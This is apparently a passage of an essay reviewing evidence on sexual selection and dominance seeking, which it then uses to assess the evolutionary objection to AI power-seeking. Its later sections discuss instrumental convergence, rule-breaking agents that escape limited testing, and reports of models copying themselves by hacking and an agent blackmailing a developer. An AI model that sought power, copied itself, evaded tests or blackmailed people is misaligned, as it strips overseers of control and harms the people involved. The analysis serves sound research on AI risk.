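Monogamy is only part of the explanation. In the 14 human societies where polygyny was common, men were still much more equal than males in the 41 polygynous mammal species, and the gap between the sexes was much smaller. One reason is that few men have several wives even where custom allows it. Ross and colleagues cite an average of 14% of married men among hunter-gatherers. Another reason may be that human children need food and care from both parents. If a man divides his land, livestock or time among several families, each additional wife adds fewer surviving children than the one before.

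Monogamy does not necessarily make reproduction equal either. In the sample's eight monogamous mammal species, reproduction was very unequal among both males and females. In many such species, a few pairs have most of the young while other adults help to raise them. In humans, reproduction was not significantly more equal among men in societies that required monogamy than among men elsewhere. The sexes differed less in inequality in these societies than in those where polygyny was common, partly because reproduction was less equal among the women. However, in 19 societies with good data on polygyny, inequality among men rose with the share of women who had co-wives.

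The comparison may exaggerate how equal men are. Ross and colleagues found many of the animal studies by searching for the term "reproductive skew", which biologists are more likely to use for species in which a few individuals do most of the breeding. The human data come mostly from people's own reports of their children. If men with several partners father some children whom other men raise as their own, these reports will make men look more equal than they are.

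### How far the figures reach into the past

These populations show how the number of children gained from an extra partner varies with law, wealth and family life. They are a weaker guide to the conditions in which human dispositions evolved. Finland's church controlled who could remarry, and Finns today can choose how many children to have. Selection can also change direction quickly. Meitern and Hõrak (2025), in *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia*, found that better-educated men had more children than other men only among those born since the 1950s.

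Living foragers vary widely, which limits their use as a model of early humans. The 18 populations include four groups known for foraging, the Hadza, !Kung, Aka and Ache, and their ratios for I range from about 1.3 to 6.2. The samples are also small, with only 25 women for the Ache. An average of these groups cannot represent the many environments in which earlier people lived.

Ross and colleagues cite Y-chromosome studies and the size difference between men and women as evidence of mild to moderate polygyny in the human past. This evidence would fit a history in which men varied more than women in number of mates, but it does not show why some men had more mates than others.

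Present-day Bateman gradients cannot settle whether men inherited a stronger drive to compete. The lack of a gain from extra partners in modern Finland is not strong evidence against such a drive, which could persist after its benefits had gone, as Bateman supposed. Extra partners do bring a gain among the Arsi Oromo, but wealth and custom may decide which men marry again, so this is not strong evidence that the drive exists. To connect partners and children to an evolved disposition, researchers would need to show that the disposition is partly heritable and that it helped people obtain mates.

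## From unequal mating success to dominance seeking

Selection favours dominance seeking in males only if males that seek rank have more offspring than males that do not. This may not be true even in a species where males vary more than females in number of mates and extra mates bring males more offspring. For dominance seeking to evolve, the tendency must also be partly heritable, meaning that genetic differences explain some of the differences between males in how much they seek rank. Otherwise the sons of successful males would be no more likely to seek rank than other males' sons.

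### How variance limits selection

Biologists measure selection on a trait by its covariance with relative offspring number, which is an individual's number of offspring divided by the average. Dividing the covariance by the trait's standard deviation gives the standardised selection differential, i, which allows comparisons between traits:

i = r · √I

Here r is the correlation between the trait and offspring number. The formula follows from the definition of a correlation, because √I is the standard deviation of relative offspring number. Since r cannot exceed 1, i cannot exceed √I. Luck raises I but also weakens the correlation, so on average it leaves i unchanged.

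The biologist Adam Jones derived a similar ceiling in 2009 for selection that acts through mating. If a trait has a correlation of r′ with number of mates, and β is the relative Bateman gradient, then

i through mating = β · r′ · √Is

The largest possible value is β√Is, the Jones index. A confounded gradient therefore gives a false ceiling.

The ceiling is the square root of I, so it differs less between the sexes than I does. In the 2016 meta-analysis, I was about 2.4 times as large in males as in females, but the ceiling was only about 1.5 times as high.

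How much the next generation changes depends on heritability, h², and on selection in both parents:

change per generation = h² · (i in fathers + i in mothers) / 2

The change is measured in standard deviations of the trait. Sons and daughters both inherit the change, unless the genes involved affect the two sexes differently. Selection on males alone can therefore make both sexes more inclined to seek rank.

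### Two groups of five males

Suppose two groups each contain five males, who father 50 young between them:

| Rank | Rank score | Offspring, group 1 | Offspring, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Second | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Third | 3 | 50 | 15 |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest | 1 | 0 | 5 |

In group 1, the third-ranking male happened to be nearby each time a female was ready to mate. In group 2, higher-ranking males tended to do better.

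| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity for selection (I) | 4 | 0.5 |
| Ceiling (√I) | 2 | 0.71 |
| Correlation between rank and offspring number (r) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Selection for higher rank (i) | 0 | 0.57 |

Group 1 has eight times the opportunity for selection but no selection for higher rank. Luck seldom makes i exactly zero in a single group. Here, i would have been 1.41 if the highest-ranking male had been the lucky one, and −1.41 if the lowest-ranking male had been. Only the average over many groups would be zero, so a high value from one small group proves little.

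Group 2 shows selection for rank, but average rank cannot rise over the generations, because every group has a top and a bottom. Traits that help males win rank can evolve, such as size, skill at making allies or the motivation to compete. Suppose the motivation to compete correlates with rank at 0.5 and affects offspring number only through rank. Selection on it is then half as strong as selection on rank, or 0.28. With a heritability of 0.3 and no selection on mothers, the next generation would be about 0.04 standard deviations more motivated. If competing also got some males killed before they could breed, the change would be smaller or might reverse.

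### When biologists treat the ceiling as the strength

Klug, Heuschele and colleagues (2010), in *The mismeasurement of sexual selection*, found that Is was the most common measure of sexual selection in papers published from 2004 to 2008. They quote several researchers who treat it as the strength of selection rather than its upper limit. To see how far Is can differ from the actual strength of selection, they simulated populations of 100 animals in which each female mated once. Males' trait scores averaged 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

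In one simulation, a male's chance of winning each female was proportional to his score. The fathers averaged about 0.52, which is 0.2 standard deviations above the average male, whatever the ratio of males to females. The ceiling changed a great deal. The values of Is below are approximations calculated from the rules of the simulation:

| | 10 males, 90 females | 50 males, 50 females | 90 males, 10 females |
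|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity for sexual selection (Is) | 0.14 | 1.0 | 8.9 |
| Ceiling (√Is) | 0.37 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Actual selection (i) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Actual selection was about half of the possible maximum in the first population and 7% of it in the last.

Actual selection and Is rose together when a few males could monopolise the females, for example when every female mated with the highest-scoring male in the population. When each female mated with the best of ten males, which Klug and colleagues consider perhaps the most realistic case, Is did not predict selection. They add that either female choice or fighting between males could produce this kind of mating. Even strong selection on a male trait may therefore not be selection for dominance.

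Real data show the same problem. Of the 36 studies from those years that reported Is, only 13 also measured selection on a particular trait, and the two measures disagreed in six of those 13. In bank voles, for example, Is was highest where males outnumbered females, but larger males had a significant advantage only at the other sex ratios.

Klug and colleagues wonder whether I_s can support any empirical conclusion. That seems too pessimistic, because I_s sets an upper limit on the strength of selection, and a low limit rules out strong selection. If I is 0.01, for example, no trait can be under selection stronger than 0.1 standard deviations. But a high limit rules out very little, and Bateman's first two principles show only that the limit is high in males.

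### Rank and reproduction in male primates

The link from unequal mating success to dominance seeking depends on a correlation between rank and offspring number, and much of the evidence on that correlation comes from primates. *Fitness-Related Benefits of Dominance in Primates* (2012) combined 94 studies of 25 species and found that dominant males mated more and had higher fecundity than subordinates.

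Von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016), in *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, estimated the mating advantage of high rank from 53 earlier results on non-human primates. The average was 0.80 on Fisher's scale, a transformation of the correlation used in meta-analysis. Their abstract reports 0.80 as an ordinary correlation, but it converts to a correlation of about 0.66 (95% interval 0.41 to 0.83). Rank would then account for roughly 44% of the variation in males' mating success.

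This is good evidence that rank helps male primates mate, but it may increase their number of offspring by less, since a male can mate with a female who is past her most fertile days. The effect on offspring also varies widely. In wild crested macaques, the top male fathered from 29% to 100% of the young, depending on the group and year, according to Huang, Arlet and colleagues (2024), in *Relationship between dominance hierarchy steepness and rank-relatedness of benefits in primates*.

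Huang and colleagues tested whether dominant animals gain more in groups where they win fights more consistently. They gathered 153 estimates from 27 species, covering both sexes, and measured the consistency of winning in four ways. None of the four measures predicted how strongly rank affected matings, feeding, births or infant survival. The researchers suggest that subordinates may offset the advantages of rank, for example by feeding elsewhere or forming alliances. Many of the estimates come from macaques, so the result may not hold for all primates. But it counts against the assumption that a male who wins more fights must father correspondingly more offspring.

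### Status among men

Von Rueden and Jaeggi's main analysis covered 288 estimates from 46 studies of men in 33 non-industrial societies. The average association between status and reproductive success was 0.19 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.31), less than a quarter of the primate figure on the same scale. The comparison is rough, because the primate figure covers only mating success while the human one combines several outcomes. When the researchers separated the outcomes, however, the association with mating success was still no higher than 0.20:

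| Outcome that goes with higher status | Polygynous societies (95% interval) | Monogamous societies (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| More surviving children | 0.30 (0.23 to 0.38) | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.26) |
| More births | 0.25 (0.18 to 0.32) | 0.25 (0.17 to 0.34) |
| Greater mating success, such as more wives or affairs or earlier marriage | 0.20 (0.13 to 0.27) | 0.13 (0.06 to 0.21) |
| Fewer deaths among children | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.01 (−0.09 to 0.11) |
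| Wives who are, for example, younger or more productive | 0.00 (−0.09 to 0.08) | 0.15 (0.07 to 0.23) |

High-status men had more mates and more births, but their children were only slightly more likely to survive, and only in polygynous societies. Von Rueden and Jaeggi conclude that status seeking has served mating more than parenting, though they note that many child deaths have causes a father cannot control. Extra wives probably don't fully explain the additional births, because status had the same association with births in monogamous societies, where high-status men may have gained by marrying earlier or marrying more fertile women.

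The association with status was 0.18 for foragers, 0.17 for people who grow crops in garden plots, 0.18 for farmers who use ploughs or draught animals, and 0.29 for herders. The researchers had expected status to matter less among foragers, many of whom share food and make decisions by consensus, but the differences were not significant, and the figure for herders came from only 15 estimates. Ross and colleagues likewise found that reproductive skew hardly varied with the way people got their food. Selection on status may therefore be older than farming.

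These averages hide differences between similar societies. The Yanomamö and the Waorani both live in the Amazon and grow crops in gardens, but warriors had more surviving children than other men only among the Yanomamö.

A correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 can produce substantial change over time because selection acts in every generation. If the correlation between status and surviving children is 0.3 and I among men is 0.5, then i is about 0.21. With a heritability of 0.3 and no selection on women, traits that fully determine status would increase by one standard deviation in about 30 generations, or less than a thousand years. Selection is rarely that steady, but small correlations are enough for dominance seeking to evolve if they persist.

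A bigger problem is that the studies measured status by traits such as height, strength, hunting skill, wealth and political influence. Von Rueden and Jaeggi consider only political influence close to status itself. A tall man or a good hunter may have more children without particularly wanting rank.

Men can also gain status through dominance, the ability to harm others, or through prestige, the ability to benefit them. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*, a review of research on a people of the Bolivian Amazon, reports that both kinds of status were associated with more children within marriage and more extramarital affairs. Only prestige was associated with fewer child deaths and with wives who had started having children earlier. People also often join forces against those who try to dominate them by coercion. Selection may therefore have favoured men who sought respect at least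 as much as men who sought control.

Heritability is also uncertain. Von Rueden and Jaeggi point out that the lineages of high-status men need not have kept their advantage, because status may depend on combinations of genes that break up when men have children. They cite Lansing and colleagues, who found that male dominance rarely affected the distribution of Y chromosomes in human populations. Since fathers pass the Y chromosome to sons, a long run of success in one male line should make its Y chromosome more common. Selection could still have acted on genes on other chromosomes.

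### Whether sexual selection makes males larger

Body size provides another test, since large males often have an advantage in fights. If sexual selection shapes competitive traits, males should be larger relative to females in species where it is stronger. Winkler, Freckleton and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-copulatory sexual selection predicts sexual size dimorphism*, combined 127 correlations from 77 studies that each compared several species. The average correlation was 0.26 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.40), and 106 of the 127 were positive.

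The correlation was also 0.26 for measures of competition before mating, but it was −0.10 and not significantly different from zero for measures of competition after mating, such as testis size. We would expect this pattern if males evolve large bodies to win mates, either by fighting or because females prefer them.

However, sexual selection explained only about 6% of the variation in size differences. Most of the studies measured sexual selection indirectly, for example by the mating system or the ratio of males to females, which may have weakened the correlation. But Winkler and colleagues also cite Janicke and Fromonteil, who used Bateman's own measures in an analysis of 59 species. They found that size differences were related to I but not to the sex difference in Bateman gradients, even though the steeper male slope is the best-supported part of Bateman's argument.

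Size differences can also have other causes. In one group of finches, males were as likely to have become the larger sex because females shrank as because males grew. Size also helps more in some kinds of fights than in others. According to *Social competition and selection in males and females*, it often decides contests in which hoofed mammals push or ram each other, but it is not always important, for example in horses, which fight by biting.

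Winkler and colleagues' results are moderate evidence that competition for mates has shaped male bodies, but only indirect evidence about motivation. A large body helps a male in fights only if he fights, so selection for fighting ability probably favours some willingness to fight. But a male can fight over one female without seeking lasting control over a group.

### Winning mates without rank

When Bateman gradients are steep, selection favours whatever gets a male more mates, which in many species is something other than dominance. One study in Klug and colleagues' survey found that mating success in giant wetas, insects whose females are bigger than the males, was related to traits associated with mobility. In some bird species, males court with aerial displays, and smaller males seem to be more agile, so sexual selection can favour small bodies.

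Even in primates with clear hierarchies, rank is only one of the ways in which males gain offspring:

- **Care.** *Caring for infants is associated with increased reproductive success* found that male mountain gorillas that interacted more with infants fathered more offspring. The researchers controlled for each male's age and rank, though rank was also strongly related to success in this population.
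- **Alliances.** *Social bonds provide multiple pathways to reproductive success in wild male chimpanzees* cites evidence that low-ranking males with a central place in the group's network of alliances were more likely to father young, whatever their rank.
- **Stable partnerships.** Guinea baboons live in small units of one male and his females, inside larger groups where males seldom fight over females. *Nested Male Reproductive Strategies in a Tolerant Multilevel Primate Society* reports that the unit's male fathered 93% of 71 infants.

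The gorilla and chimpanzee findings are correlations, so some other quality could make a male both sociable and successful. Making friends can also be part of seeking rank, because alliances can help a male rise. In Assamese macaques, males with stronger bonds formed more coalitions, later rose in rank and eventually fathered more young.

Dominance can still matter a great deal in bonobos. In two wild groups, top-ranking males fathered nine of 11 young, and *Paternity and kin structure among neighbouring groups in wild bonobos at Wamba* concludes that males share reproduction less equally in bonobos than in chimpanzees. Eleven young are a small sample, but the share fathered by top-ranking males was also high in a second bonobo population, at 62%.

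### Why females seek rank

Rank can also bring food, safety and healthier young, so dominance seeking could evolve without any competition for mates. *The effect of dominance rank on female reproductive success in social mammals* (Shivani, Huchard and Lukas, 2022) combined 444 estimates from 187 studies of 86 non-human species. Higher-ranking females had greater reproductive success, with an average effect of about 0.25 or 0.28, depending on the statistical method. This effect is at least as large as the average association between status and reproductive success in men.

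The true effect may be smaller than reported, because small studies reported larger effects and significant results were about four times as likely to be published as clearly non-significant ones. But the estimated effect stayed above zero even for the largest samples.

Female rank most strongly affected how early females began to breed and how many offspring they had over their lifetimes, and it affected infant survival least. It mattered most in species where one dominant female does nearly all the breeding and other females help her. The evidence that food explains the benefit of high rank is weaker. Shivani and colleagues had expected rank to matter more when food was scarce, but they found similar benefits across ecological conditions. The 2012 primate meta-analysis found no significant effect of rank on how well females fed.

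Selection for rank can be as strong in females as in males even if the ceiling on selection is lower in females. For example, if the male ceiling is 1.5 times as high, selection is equally strong in both sexes when the correlation between rank and offspring number is 1.5 times as strong in females. We can't tell whether this is so from measures of variance alone.

Spotted hyenas show how misleading such measures can be. Females compete more than males, and daughters usually inherit their mother's rank, while sons lose it when they leave to join another clan. In *The legacy of privilege* (2026), Mosna, Courtiol and colleagues compared reproductive inequality in the two sexes over eight generations. Inequality in yearly offspring was greater among males, as Bateman would have predicted, but when they counted later descendants, inequality soon became greater among females.

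Neuroscience News' *New Study Flips Core Rule of Evolution* reports that about 10% of the young in a hyena clan had a top-ranking mother and 20% had a top-ranking grandmother. These figures are weak evidence that privilege builds up, because each hyena has one mother but two grandmothers. If 10% of mothers in each generation held top rank, about 19% of young would have at least one top-ranking grandmother by chance. The better evidence is that inequality grew faster among females than among males.

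High-ranking hyenas eat first, grow faster and live longer, so females have reason to compete for rank regardless of what they gain from extra mates. But a daughter of the top female inherits her rank socially, whether or not she is unusually driven to dominate. The family can therefore reproduce successfully for generations without spreading genes for dominance seeking.

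## Whether the evidence supports the evolutionary objection to AI power-seeking

Natural selection can favour rank seeking in males, females or both. Pinker, Zador and LeCun infer from this that an AI system, which did not evolve, would not want power unless people built it to.

### The objection and its premises

In 2015 Pinker wrote that "AI dystopias project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defined intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and said the goal has to come from somewhere else. He attributed despots and serial killers to natural selection acting on "testosterone-sensitive circuits" in one species of primate. He found it telling that many technology prophets never imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate anyone.

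Zador and LeCun made a similar case in Scientific American in 2019. They argue that intelligence helped our primate ancestors win rank and have offspring, so people easily mistake it for the source of the wish to dominate. AI systems never needed to evolve a survival instinct, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Their animal evidence contrasts the sexes. Male elephants often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate, while female Asian elephants cooperate without a clear hierarchy. Male orangutans occasionally fight over females, and the females do not seek dominance. They conclude that dominance seeking correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence, though they give no measurements of either.

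The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander accused Pinker of saying, or promoting others who said, that people fear AI only because they are male. In late 2026, Pinker disputed this in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), but repeated that most stories of AI doom are "preposterous". The 2015 essay mostly supports his denial, because it accuses people of picturing machines as alpha males, which women could do as well as men.

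The objection has five premises, and only one of them depends on a difference between males and females:

| Premise | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| 1. Intelligence is the ability to reach goals and does not supply them | How one defines intelligence |
| 2. Animals seek dominance because natural selection favoured it | Natural selection in general |
| 3. Males seek dominance more than equally intelligent females do | A sex difference |
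| 4. AI systems have not gone through natural selection | Natural selection in general |
| 5. Nothing else would make an AI system seek power, unless people intended it | No biological claim |

The conclusion is that advanced AI will not seek power by default. It depends on the fifth premise, which neither essay states in this form, but not on the third. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* restates the objection without appealing to a sex difference, tracing selfishness and aggression to Darwinian evolution in general.

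The third premise gives some support to the first. If males and females of a species are about equally intelligent but only the males fight for rank, intelligence alone cannot explain the fighting. This argument is reasonable, but it leaves open whether something other than evolution could have the same effect.

### With and without Bateman's principle

If Bateman's principle were false, and males gained no more from extra mates than females do, the objection would lose one explanation of male dominance. Pinker, Zador and LeCun could still say that evolution produced the drive for rank, since high-ranking female mammals also tend to leave more offspring.

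The same finding makes "along female lines" a poor description of a mind without ambition. Asian elephants and orangutans fit Zador and LeCun's argument, but female spotted hyenas compete for rank more than males do, so an AI that developed like a female hyena would not be reassuring.

Even if Bateman's principle held fully in every species, it would help explain why males seek dominance more than females, but not why either sex seeks it at all. If males scored 8 and females 5 on some scale of dominance seeking, the greater value of mates to males might account for the 3-point gap, but not for the 5 points that both sexes share.

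The animal evidence supports the second premise, that natural selection can produce a drive for rank, but it does not show that selection is the only possible source of power-seeking. Every animal in the data evolved, so biologists have no unevolved animals for comparison. The claim about AI requires the converse, that there would be no power-seeking without such selection, and the obvious place to test that is in AI systems themselves.

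### Power as a means to other goals

The usual reply to the objection is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would all find power and resources useful. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead."

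In Russell's joke, someone tells a robot to fetch coffee. If anyone switches the robot off on the way, the coffee won't arrive. A robot that plans well enough to see this has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it has no fear of death and nobody mentioned survival. Similar reasoning applies to money, computing power and access to other systems. For example, a machine trying to settle a hard mathematical conjecture might do it sooner with more computers, so it has a reason to get them.

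This reply accepts the first premise, that goals do not come from intelligence, but rejects the fifth. It even fits Pinker's definition of intelligence as skill at finding means to a goal, because a more intelligent system should be better at noticing that power is such a means.

In a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Pinker again criticised the idea that a tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". Commenters on the forum thread *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* objected that he was answering an argument his opponents do not make. They have a point, because Pinker's first example of a preposterous scenario in his September letter is an AI that consumes human bodies as raw material for paperclips. However far-fetched, that scenario does not involve an AI seeking rank.

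The same is true of a scenario that Pinker (2026) quotes at the start of *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* It comes from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander helped to write, in which an AI covers the land with factories and solar panels and kills people after finding them "too much of an impediment". The AI's lack of testosterone is not a reason to doubt this scenario, though there are many reasons to doubt it.

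A small calculation shows how the thesis works and what it assumes. Suppose an agent can bring about either of two outcomes with the access it has. If it first obtains more access, it can choose from six outcomes, the original two and four new ones. Its goal is random, in the sense that each outcome has a value to the agent drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The best of the six is equally likely to be any of them, so more access lets the agent do better in four cases out of six. The share falls if getting access has a cost, for example because people penalise it:

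| Cost of getting more access | Share of goals for which it is worth getting |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 12% |

This calculation includes no ancestors or rivals, and the agent doesn't value power for its own sake. More access still helps with most goals if the agent gives up nothing to get it, though it doesn't help an agent that can already reach the only outcome it values. But the result depends on drawing goals at random, which no developer does, and on how much the agent must give up for access, which people can partly control.

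Pinker anticipated part of this reply in 2015. He considered an AI so good at one of its goals, such as commandeering energy, that it would override others, such as human safety. His answer was about engineering and did not depend on evolution. He argued that engineers would build in safeguards and would have plenty of time to do so, because progress was slow and human-level AI was "still the standard 15-to-25 years away".

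The claim that progress would be slow has held up poorly. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, points out that Pinker repeatedly doubted that language models would improve much, and that an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Pinker replies that intelligence is not a single quantity and that any system is good at some problems and not at others. He may be right, but a system can be bad at many things and still plan well enough to see that extra computers would be useful.

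### From ideal planners to trained systems

The calculation describes an agent that always picks the best option. Defenders of the objection can answer that real AI systems are trained, and that what would be useful to a perfect planner does not show what a trained system will do. According to Quillette, the argument from instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. Human Progress adds that two equally intelligent agents can have entirely different aims, or none, in which case they might do nothing.

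Arepo (2026) goes further in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, arguing that writers have defined the thesis so vaguely that it may make no real predictions, and that on its best reading it has predicted AI behaviour poorly. Arepo, who disclaims expertise in the field, wants a framework better supported by evidence.

"Power is useful for most goals" is too vague. It could be about all conceivable goals, the goals that training tends to produce, or what a system does on an ordinary day. The first version is easy to defend but implies little about actual machines. The third would be very informative, but the coffee example does not establish it. A robot might fetch coffee thousands of times without considering the off switch, because training rewarded it for walking to the kitchen and never for thinking about its own survival.

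On the other side, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI far beyond human ability would very likely be goal-directed and pursue the wrong goals. It sets out the view of research scientists at MIRI, which expects such AI to cause human extinction if people build it with current methods. If they are right about goal-directedness, the ideal planner becomes a better model of AI systems as they improve.

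The objection is therefore more convincing for a program that answers one question and stops than for an agent that runs a company's marketing for a year, with a budget and permission to hire. Neither has an evolutionary past, but the program has little use for money or access, while the agent has plenty of use for both. Companies also have commercial reasons to want agents of this kind.

The appeal to training shows only that a trained system does not have to seek power, which is weaker than the objection's claim that it would not. Training could even give a model human tendencies without the evolved instincts behind them, because language models learn from human writing, which depicts many people scheming for position.

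### Selection among AI systems

The fourth premise, that AI systems have not gone through natural selection, is also open to dispute. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that selection needs only variation, a way to retain traits across generations, and differences in how widely the variants spread. AI systems could meet all three conditions, since companies build different systems, copy the successful ones and drop the rest. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armies to drive this selection.

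Hendrycks's main example concerns the limits that people place on an agent. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options. It may seldom use them, but when breaking the law is advantageous, it will do better than the first, and rivals will copy it. He concludes that even if some developers build altruistic systems, less altruistic ones may outcompete them.

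Hendrycks calls the trait that selection favors "selfishness", but he uses the word broadly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his argument, counts an AI as behaving selfishly when it automates a task and leaves people without work, even if it has no concept of a human. Selection for selfishness in this sense could happen without any system seeking control over anyone.

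Hendrycks also predicts power-seeking on the grounds that agents can use power to reach their goals, which is the instrumental convergence argument again. Selection would favour power-seeking agents only if power helped them do what their users pay for, so the evolutionary and instrumental convergence arguments are less independent than they look. Selection adds a way for the trait to spread even if few systems have it at first.

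Quillette describes Boudry's reply, developed with the philosopher Simon Friederich. They accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but compare it to breeding domestic animals. Breeders decide which animals reproduce and can choose the docile ones. Developers and customers likewise want obedient systems, so even ruthless competition need not favour selfish ones. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be very dangerous if they went "feral", meaning they reproduced on their own and competed without human supervision.

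A numerical example illustrates how they differ. Suppose 1% of the agents in use are willing to break rules, and companies copy these agents 10% more than the others in each round because they get more done. The rule-breakers will be in the majority after 49 rounds. Now suppose developers also test every agent in each round and discard the rule-breakers they catch. If they catch more than about 9% of the rule-breakers each round, the rule-breakers' share will fall instead. The example includes both competition and domestication, and the outcome depends on how large the rule-breakers' advantage is and how well the tests detect them.

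The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels doubt that the tests will be good enough. In *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. Boudry answered that they had overstated how close the dangerous kind of evolution is.

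Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their behaviour, and a limited number of trials can miss rare failures. If an agent misbehaves in one task out of 10,000 and developers test it on 500, they have about a 5% chance of seeing a failure. That chance would be too low to stop the rule-breakers in the example above. But an agent that breaks rules so rarely would probably gain much less than 10% from it, and if its advantage were below 5%, even these tests would hold it back. Müller and colleagues' worry is therefore stronger for single catastrophic failures, which can do harm without spreading first, than for a steady drift towards selfishness.

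Zador and LeCun wrote that AI systems had never passed through natural selection. Boudry and Friederich defend a weaker premise, that people control the selection. Defenders of the objection who rely on this premise have to show that people will keep that control, which depends on how well companies and governments supervise AI and cannot be determined from studies of fruit flies or primates.

### Models that copy themselves

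Experiments on AI systems bear on the fifth premise more directly than anything in biology. Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Pan and colleagues as finding that current systems have copied themselves without explicit prompting. They also cite a 2026 paper, *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate*, as reporting that models made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting security weaknesses in other computers. A copy on another machine is a resource that an organism with a survival instinct might be expected to want.

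These results could mean that the models have a drive to copy themselves, that they copy themselves as a means to complete a task, or only that they are able to copy themselves when a situation requires it. If they have a drive, they should copy themselves during many unrelated tasks, including tasks where a copy doesn't help. If copying is a means to a task, it should appear when it helps and stop when researchers remove the benefit.

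The word "can" in the 2026 paper's title refers to ability. The 2025 result is more interesting because the copying happened without an explicit request, but the assigned goal may still have made copying an obvious step. Neither result establishes a drive. Müller and colleagues write that the copying is not yet a consequence of evolution, though they fear that it could lead to uncontrolled evolution.

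Zador and LeCun argue that AI systems would not try to take over because they lack a survival instinct. Self-copying would weaken this objection even if it were only a means to finish a task, since a system could do it without that instinct. Whether copying is a means or a drive matters more for prevention, because developers could discourage copying as a means by removing its benefit or making it harder, while a drive might persist.

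Müller and colleagues also argue that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, and cite an *IEEE Spectrum* article from March 2026 about an AI agent that blackmailed a developer. Blackmail looks more like seeking power over someone than self-copying does. But a single case cannot show whether the agent would have blackmailed the developer with nothing to gain. To find out, researchers would have to give the same system many tasks, vary whether leverage over a person helps with them, and count how often the system seeks leverage when leverage does not help.
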